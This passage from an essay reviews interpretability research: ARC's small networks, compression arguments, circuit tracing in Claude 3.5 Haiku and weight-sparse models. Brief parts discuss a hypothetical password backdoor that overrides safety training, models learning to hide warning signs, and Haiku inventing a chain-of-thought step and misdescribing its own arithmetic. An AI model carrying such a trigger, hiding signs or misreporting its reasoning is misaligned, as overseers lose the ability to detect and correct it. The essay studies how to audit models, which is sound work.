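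Even so, researchers with full access to a far smaller network can fail to explain it. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained by gradient descent on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

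These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at each step. The smallest has 10 parameters and two neurons that carry information from one step to the next. It reads only two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC used its analysis of the trained network to build a perfect version by hand. There, the first neuron's final value is the second number minus the first, and the second neuron's is the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by 0. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, and the network outputs the first position.

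The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two output scores is a multiple of the first number minus a multiple of the second. The multiples depend on the signs and sizes of the two numbers, which gives six cases. In four of them, the signs and relative sizes of the multiples guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the multiples should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network gives the wrong answer when the two numbers are nearly equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured.

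The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every case separately would already be too laborious to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to group similar cases. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, and built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

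The third network has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, and another stores how far the most recent number exceeds that maximum. The other three are based on the largest number left when certain inputs are excluded.

Such values are useful for finding the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7. The number whose removal lowers the maximum is the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. Most of the 11 neurons in the trained network that ARC could not explain have strong connections to many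 others. The small errors in ARC's approximate descriptions also add up as the neurons get more complicated.

### What counts as an explanation?

ARC's verdict depends on a strict standard. A method must estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, and must be at least as accurate as testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For a full understanding, ARC also requires that the explanation not rely on too many unexplained coincidences. The 10-parameter network easily passes the comparison with sampling, because a few calculations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of trials. The 32-parameter network roughly passes, and the 432-parameter network fails.

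ARC asks this of an explanation because it hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, which ordinary testing might never reveal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that happens only when three independent conditions hold. The event is so rare that estimating its probability by trial and error would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could study each separately and would need only about three million. Such an estimate does not have to be readable, and ARC says its work is perhaps not best described as "interpretability".

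A looser standard would change the conclusion about the 432-parameter network. If a compact explanation only has to predict most of the network's answers, "it picks the second-largest number" is enough, because it is right 95.3% of the time. If the explanation must also describe some of the mechanism, ARC's account of five neurons is a good start. But neither predicts when the network will be wrong, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect short explanations to miss such exceptions.

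A description of a network's task is not always even a rough guide to its mechanism. For an earlier puzzle, *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* reports working out how a small transformer labeled its inputs but failing to recover the rule that had produced its training labels. The paper argues that the network had never learned that rule.

ARC challenged other researchers to find a method for the 432-parameter network that matches random sampling. Keane, a reader who took up the challenge, found that an AlgZoo network was always right when he set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the smaller inputs. Almost every ablation he tried made the network worse, so few of its parts appear to be redundant. Keane also wrote a formula for the network's final state in this simplified case, but said he did not yet understand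 everything. Nobody seems to have met the challenge by early December 2026.

ARC has made progress on untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks statistics, such as averages and variances, through the layers instead of running individual inputs. The method is more efficient than sampling, at least when efficiency is measured in arithmetic operations. But chance variations tend to average out in random networks, a little like the motions of molecules in air. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and a method for trained networks must also account for this. ARC has since started a public contest to improve its methods, again for random networks.

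### Fewer weights can be harder to explain

The network that adds modulo 113 has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC could not explain, but it is easier to understand. One reason may be that addition around a circle has a symmetry that finding the second-largest number lacks. The smaller network's recurrent design is probably not the main obstacle, since *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition also use only a few frequencies.

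Another reason may be the size of the networks. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 neurons for five frequencies, so each neuron could specialize, whereas the AlgZoo network had only 16 neurons for a task that takes 22 in ARC's own design. McCracken and colleagues found direct evidence that width helps. In narrow networks, many neurons mixed a second frequency with their main one, and this became rarer as the networks got wider. Wolfram's readable array for rule 30 was also larger than the unreadable ones. These are only a few toy problems, but in all of them the more compressed system was harder to understand.

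Being able to see every part of the system was not enough to explain how it worked in any of these cases. Wolfram could see every cell of his arrays, and ARC can read all 432 parameters. Visibility helped most with modular addition, where researchers had a precise guess about the mechanism and could test it by replacing neurons with formulas. Gradient descent did not reliably find the best solution. ARC's handmade networks were more accurate than the trained ones at all three sizes, although the largest of them needed extra neurons. But gradient descent with weight decay produced an orderly mechanism when the task allowed one and the network had enough capacity for it. A language model has far more capacity than any of these networks, but it also has far more to store.

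## The argument from size: a terabyte of weights and a page of explanation

The 432 parameters of ARC's unexplained network would fit into less than two kilobytes. The weights of an advanced language model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distill its behavior into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They argue that if someone could, developers could probably have built a far simpler and more efficient model instead.

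This last step holds only for an explanation that has to reproduce everything the model does, and most interpretability researchers need much less than that. A library's shelving rule fits in a sentence and predicts where any of its books should be, even though nobody could reconstruct the books from it. A paragraph on what determines whether a model refuses a request could be just as useful without containing the rest of the information in its weights.

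Developers could also, to some extent, have built smaller models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) reports that capability per weight keeps rising. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says it doubles about every three and a half months, and gives the example of a 2026 model with 7 billion weights that matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on standard tests. But a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte, so a tenfold reduction hardly gets us closer to one. Smaller models are not necessarily readable either. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, reported that researchers could not readily compress networks for recognizing photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand the compressed versions.

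### How short could a description be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For example, a function might take a whole number below one million and return the remainder after division by 7. A table of its values has a million entries, but a program can compute it in one line. If we change the answers for ten numbers picked at random, the program has to list these exceptions. Each exception takes about 20 bits to identify the number and 3 bits to give its new answer, so the program grows by about 230 bits, or 29 bytes.

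The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a translator from one language to another adds a fixed length. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every function, so the size of a model's file gives only an upper limit on the complexity of its behavior, and the true figure could be much lower. The network that learned to add modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights, which take up roughly 900 kilobytes at four bytes each. Once it answers every question correctly, one line of code gives the same answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a network's description length typically falls when it goes from memorizing to generalizing in this way, although the number of weights stays the same.

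Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove the Complexity Gap Theorem. Rao treats a model as a function *f* that gives one definite output for each input, and an explanation as another function *g* that also gives an output for each input. Write *K*(*f*) and *K*(*g*) for their complexities. The theorem is that if

*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then *f* and *g* differ on at least one input. To prove it, suppose they never differ. Then they are the same function, and the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*. So *K*(*f*) cannot be larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption.

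The theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition. In the example above, the one-line rule without the exceptions is shorter than the full program, so it must be wrong on at least one input. It is wrong on ten inputs out of a million, but the theorem would also hold if the rule were wrong on half of them. Rao also proves a minimum for the largest error, but this is only the smallest possible difference between a correct output and an incorrect one. If the output is a probability rounded to six decimal places, the minimum is 0.000001.

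Rao distinguishes the average error over the inputs people are likely to use from the worst error on any input. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about edge cases, and so about the worst error. The theorem supports them to the extent that a shorter explanation must lose something, but we can't tell from the theorem whether the explanation will miss a dangerous answer or the year a bridge opened.

Rao's results about smooth functions are a weaker reason for pessimism than they first appear. One way to approximate such a function is to divide the space of possible inputs into boxes and store one value for each. With ten slices along each dimension, two dimensions need 100 boxes and a hundred dimensions need 10¹⁰⁰. This shows that the box method is inefficient, but a shorter one may exist. Rao also gives a lower limit on the error of any short explanation, but this result is wrong as stated, because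 it would apply even to a function that always returns 0. A more useful result for interpretability is that restricting the inputs to those near a chosen one never increases the worst-case error of the best explanation of a given length.

### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

Quan Cheng's *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* offers a different argument, which does not depend on measuring length. Suppose someone could explain a language model fully, which Cheng takes to mean writing a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the dominant kind of AI in the 1980s. But expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that the capabilities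 language models have beyond expert systems are exactly those that no set of rules can capture.

Builders of expert systems interviewed specialists and turned their answers into IF-THEN rules. MYCIN, an early example from the 1970s, used about 600 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Systems built this way proved limited, but Cheng's argument requires a claim about every possible set of readable rules, whatever its length or origin.

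A list of a model's weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, is also a set of rules that a person can read one line at a time. The list does exactly what the model does on every input, so it is not weaker than the model. This contradicts the claim that any set of readable rules is an expert system and therefore weaker than the model.

Cheng could reasonably reply that nobody can read a trillion lines, but that returns to the argument from size. The failure of systems with hundreds or thousands of rules also does not show what ten million rules could do. Interviews don't reveal every rule that people follow, either. English speakers say "a little red box" and rarely "a red little box", though most could not state the rule for ordering adjectives. Linguists worked it out by studying how people talk. Interpretability researchers can likewise study a network without asking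 it for its rules.

Cheng argues that some skills are impossible to write down even in principle, because all the variables depend on each other continuously. For Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, the best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment earlier. IF-THEN rules describe this clumsily, but equations can describe variables that affect each other, as they do for wind, pressure and temperature. Cheng regards equations as discrete approximations too, and thinks they may lose something essential. This objection is weak for a language model, which already runs on a digital computer as a finite series of operations on rounded numbers.

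Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote a more modest remark, made by Hinton in 2018, about the lack of simple rules for recognizing pedestrians. Decades of failure to write such rules are good evidence that programmers cannot think of them unaided, but weaker evidence about what programmers could find by examining a network that already does the task. Researchers found that a trained network adds whole numbers using five waves, a method few programmers would have thought of. But the rules inside a good pedestrian detector may be far longer.

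### How much of the file is facts?

A language model may need most of its weights to store facts, and only a small part for the procedures that researchers most want to understand. Li divides a model's weights into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can make the procedures more compact, but an arbitrary fact takes up a minimum amount of space however good the training is. For example, recording which of about 500 possible years a university was founded in takes about 9 bits.

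*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training on random data, which has no patterns to learn. Small GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same rate holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is tens of thousands of times larger, it could store about 0.7 terabytes of random data.

Li then tested real models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from famous facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 models with public weights, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning had improved quickly. Writing out a chain of thought added only about two points, though it can greatly raise scores on mathematics problems. We would expect these results if storing facts takes space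 that better methods cannot reduce. But the test does not show what share of the weights stores facts, and Li's three-way division of the weights is conceptual and does not identify which weights do what.

More direct evidence comes from removing parts of the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked at how sharply a model's loss rises, on average over many texts, when the weights change in a particular direction. The average rises sharply for directions that matter for many texts, but hardly at all for a direction that matters for only one memorized passage. They removed the directions with the smallest average effect from three layers of a model with 7 billion weights, then compared the edited model's performance with the original's.

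| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. It became much worse at naming companies' chief executives but stayed about as good at naming countries' largest cities.

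So logical reasoning seems to depend less than recall does on these narrowly used parts of the weights. Arithmetic is harder to classify. In one example, the edited model reasoned through a word problem exactly as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorized such sums or needed the removed directions to calculate precisely.

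Developers can also separate facts from procedures on purpose. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a core model of 160 million weights together with a bank of 4.6 billion. For each question, a program finds the topic and adds 18 million weights from the bank to the core. The combination performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice the size of the core. With a larger core of 1.4 billion weights, adding a memory about a tenth that size raised accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned elements from 17% to 83%. Someone explaining such a system could describe how the lookup works and treat the bank's contents as data, but they would still have to explain the core, which has 160 million weights even in the smaller model.

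Because some of the weights store facts, a model's size is weaker evidence that its mechanism is complicated. Edge cases are still a concern, because a dangerous exception can be as small as a harmless fact. A rule that overrides a model's safety training when the prompt contains a certain password might need little more space than a few stored dates, and would be just as hard to notice in a terabyte of weights.

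### Explaining the training instead of the result

Another way to describe a model's weights is to specify how to produce them. Running the same training program on the same data, with the same random seed and the same order of additions, gives the same weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights therefore cannot be much more than the combined length of the program, the data and these settings.

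The training program is short, but the recipe for the model also includes the data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would fill about 66 terabytes at two bytes each, while its weights fill about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. Even compressed, the data would make the recipe very long, so it is short only for someone who already has the data. That person would also have to repeat the whole training run to learn what the model does. Like the table for rule 110, the recipe describes a system exactly without making its behavior easy to predict.

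Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless think the recipe is the best thing to explain. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students can understand those lines, but nobody can explain as simply how the millions of resulting weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go seems to need an enormous number of rules, and however many a player learns, the ones left out still matter a great deal. This may be why centuries of instructional books have not captured the game. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with broad human abilities to be even harder to compress than one that plays Go, because most of what it contains comes from a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or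 foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones, and they could not work out these facts from a general principle.

For the same reason, Lillicrap and Kording doubt that neuroscientists will find a short theory of the brain like the theory of gases. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be different and may carry effects of experience from as far back as birth. They therefore want neuroscientists to study how brains learn. For artificial networks, they recommend explaining the architecture, the training goal and the rule for changing the weights. These fit into a few equations, and engineers can use them to build new systems, while an explanation of one network's weights may be of little use for the next.

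This proposal works best for questions about networks in general. In the networks that add numbers, an analysis of training explained why each neuron settles on one frequency. The proposal works less well for predicting what a particular model will do. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code had chosen the fine-tuning method and all 6,000 examples, but they were still surprised when the model praised dictators. To explain that behavior, other researchers had to look inside the trained model. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

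### Could something hidden overturn the answer?

Even a correct explanation of one behavior might fail because of something elsewhere in the model. This objection came up in December 2025 in the comments on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The essay defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks and cites recent progress toward simpler circuits.

One commenter thought full understanding of an AI was unattainable if it means that a particular person can answer any question about the AI without handing the question to another system. The world is full of detail, AIs take in much of it, and nobody can hold it all in mind. Looking up the relevant parts of the model for each question would not be enough to make the person certain of the answer, because they would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that requires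 knowing all the detail.

The second part of this objection is too strong, because we can sometimes rule out interference without understanding whatever might interfere. Suppose a circuit gives the correct answer a lead of 5 points over every alternative, and a calculation shows that the rest of the network can never reduce that lead by more than 3. The correct answer then stays ahead whatever the rest of the network does, and a computer can check the calculation, so nobody has to remember it.

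Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried something similar with small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a program takes a model's weights and an explanation of them and calculates an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. An accurate explanation allows a better guarantee with less computation. Gross and colleagues found that understanding shortened the proofs, but small errors with no apparent structure accumulated and weakened the guarantees.

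Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which can change the lead by 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, they all act in the same direction and change the lead by 10, which is more than enough to overturn a lead of 5. If their directions are independent and random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically only about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

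The commenter on Gao's essay had considered this kind of approximate assurance and had become less hopeful about it. Models can compensate when researchers remove a part, and some attention heads suppress the answer that others promote. Both make it hard to isolate one part's effect. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call such work ambitious, but liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

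Approximate assurance doesn't require a person to know everything in the model. But it does require an assumption about the part nobody has examined, here that the 1,000 effects are independent. Training might have made them work together, and a user trying thousands of prompts might find one that makes them act in the same direction. So I would trust such an estimate more for a model's accuracy on ordinary questions than for whether it contains a password that turns off its safety rules.

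A mathematician who read the essay asked whether researchers might find a separate explanation for each small region of the possible inputs but no single explanation that covers every region. A question about one region would then require only one explanation, but a guarantee about the whole model would require all of them, and together they could be as long as the weights.

Another reader defended the ambitious goal because training a model against a warning sign may teach it to hide the sign, while understanding the cause might let developers fix it. The reader thought that present methods could make progress toward that goal with ten years of work and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

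Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) is less optimistic. Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds numbers, doubts that human researchers will ever make interpretability truly reliable, although he is not very confident about this and finds it hard to predict what many advanced AIs could achieve. He recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, such as monitoring chains of thought. Two methods that each miss one dangerous model in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if the same hidden structure causes both to miss the same models.

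## Circuits found in language models and what they leave out

Experiments can partly answer whether a terabyte of weights contains short mechanisms. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces a single token of its answer. In November 2025 OpenAI instead trained small models whose circuits are simple enough to draw in full.

### How to draw an attribution graph

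Single neurons are a poor starting point for finding circuits because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore begin by building a more readable replacement for part of the model.

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features instead of neurons. A feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The training penalizes both errors and having many features active at once. The largest of these networks for Haiku has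 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

This copy is rough. Its average error in reproducing Haiku's MLP outputs is 21.7%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the researchers let the replacement run by itself, and its most probable next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.)

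So they patch the replacement separately for each prompt they study. They record where attention moved information on that prompt and hold this fixed. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. The patched version gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt. The error terms contain whatever the features missed and have no interpretation.

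With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. If two features with activations 2 and 3 connect to a third with weights 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1.0 and −0.6, or 0.4 together. The attribution graph has a point for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output, and an arrow for each contribution. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that influence the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

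### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". Haiku could have first identified the state as Texas, as a person would, or it could have memorized a link between the two cities. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use both methods at once.

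The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so this is strong evidence for the intermediate step.

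Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object that graphs and circuits are simplified stand-ins for the model, and that the concepts in them often come from the person explaining it. This is a real risk, because people choose the labels and groups. But Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs before measuring the effects of their interventions, and the swap to California would probably have failed if "Texas" were just their name for a miscellaneous set of features.

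The researchers also studied why Haiku sometimes makes things up. When a user asks it a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for well-known people and topics suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model has not stored the relevant fact, the suppression can happen anyway, and Haiku invents an answer. The researchers found some evidence that this was why it gave a false answer when asked to name a paper by a particular author. People who know about this mechanism can look for more errors among half-familiar names.

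Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is a rough impression that they call hard to quantify. The published examples all come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Planning a rhyme

An attribution graph explains one token, but most questions people have about language models are about whole answers. The best evidence from this work on longer behavior comes from poems. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Intervening on these features at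 other tokens did not change the final word.

So one choice at one token can explain much of a line. But the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the replacement model lacks features for some of the planned words. They also found a case in which Haiku worked backward from a target answer and made up an intermediate result in its chain of thought that would lead there, although the text alone looked like an ordinary calculation.

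A chain of thought with thousands of tokens is far longer than a line of verse. Explaining one in the same way would take thousands of graphs, unless researchers could tell in advance which tokens mattered.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a harder test of whether models use short procedures, because a short one is already well known. Haiku does not appear to use it. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the answer is around 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When a user asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

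Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes separately. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for two separate routes than for any exact account of the digits.

Between the input digits and the answer are features for pairs of endings, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. Suppose a feature receives *p*(*a*) from the first number and *q*(*b*) from the second, and is active when *p*(*a*) + *q*(*b*) is above zero. Could it detect every sum equal to 5? It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

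(*p*(1) + *q*(4)) + (*p*(2) + *q*(3)) = (*p*(1) + *q*(3)) + (*p*(2) + *q*(4))

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A network of this kind therefore cannot compute the sum of the two numbers in a single step.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a similar patchwork in the neurons of four open models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They used only problems that the models answered correctly. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last token, and the MLPs in the second half of the network build up the answer there. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its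 performance by their measure. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the later MLPs to build up the answer.

Most of these neurons follow a rough rule. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. If a second neuron did the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers between 140 and 160, 158 would be the only answer that all three made more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. They counted a neuron as a match if the problems that most strongly activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers, so many of the matches may be loose. They call the models' method a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorize the answers nor use a robust algorithm.

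This makes it less likely that a language model contains the short procedure a programmer would write. The small network that adds modulo 113 needed only five frequencies, but Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 features that are prominent when their 18-layer model adds two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so a description with one line per feature would be nearly a third as long as a table of all the answers.

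But the features do more than a table could. The one for endings in 6 and 9 is also active in lists of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared by adding 36 to the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for endings in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

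Later work also suggests that models reuse the same parts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already readable, so copying them may supply the finished answer instead of repairing the calculation.

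Researchers have not settled on the best description of how language models do arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing* cites a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark that describes addition using remainders and waves, much like the circular method in small networks. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that some studies find heuristics, others find more orderly mechanisms, such as separate pathways for different digits, and there is still no unified account. The heuristics may be pieces of a simpler pattern, or training may simply have accumulated whatever rules helped.

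### Models trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models designed to have simpler circuits than ordinary models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections. The models learned to continue Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

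For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, which determines the closing mark. Disabling these few parts ruins the model's performance on the task.

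Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The average falls as more tokens follow the brackets. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability as well.

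Hendrycks and Hiscott expect short explanations to leave out edge cases. Here the researchers found an edge case by reading the explanation, and it also appeared in models they had not analyzed. However, they chose the task partly because it is very simple.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has tens of thousands of times as many.

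In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares these results with the 2022 circuit that GPT-2 uses to supply a name in a sentence. That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it leaves the MLPs unexplained. The new circuits explain behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model and the new ones come from models trained to be easy to interpret. The new results therefore do not show that ordinary models are easy to interpret.

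In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured the difference one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, collected the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had another language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in a model trained on children's stories matters near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then checked the rule on new text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed. The last column counts a weight only if its rule held reliably across ten further samples.

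| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training helps. Ordinary models may still have short mechanisms despite their low figures, because a mechanism may be spread over many weights that each also do other things. But even in OpenAI's sparse model, most of the surviving weights had no reliable short description. Gao likewise writes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

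### Back to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single mark. A second test, about when a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

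By August 2026 there was a cheaper method that starts from the ordinary model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a matrix of weights *W* with a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Information passes from *A* to *B* through a row of intermediate units. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it off separately. They can find the units without training a new network. Yan and colleagues used this method to extract circuits that reproduced the same share of a task with fewer connections than circuits from competing methods.

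They replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. They replaced all 48 matrices in the transformer layers only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and had to train the remaining values further because the approximation errors added up. Their main results also measure how small the circuits are, not how well a person understands them.

### A disputed record

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that the field had produced almost no returns, and they listed five disappointments. The oldest is feature visualization, which generates pictures that strongly activate a neuron in an image network. Some pictures look like whiskers, but many are unrecognizable, and many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. The next is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a decision. A 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed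 when researchers filled some of the network's layers with random values, so the maps could not have reflected what the network had learned.

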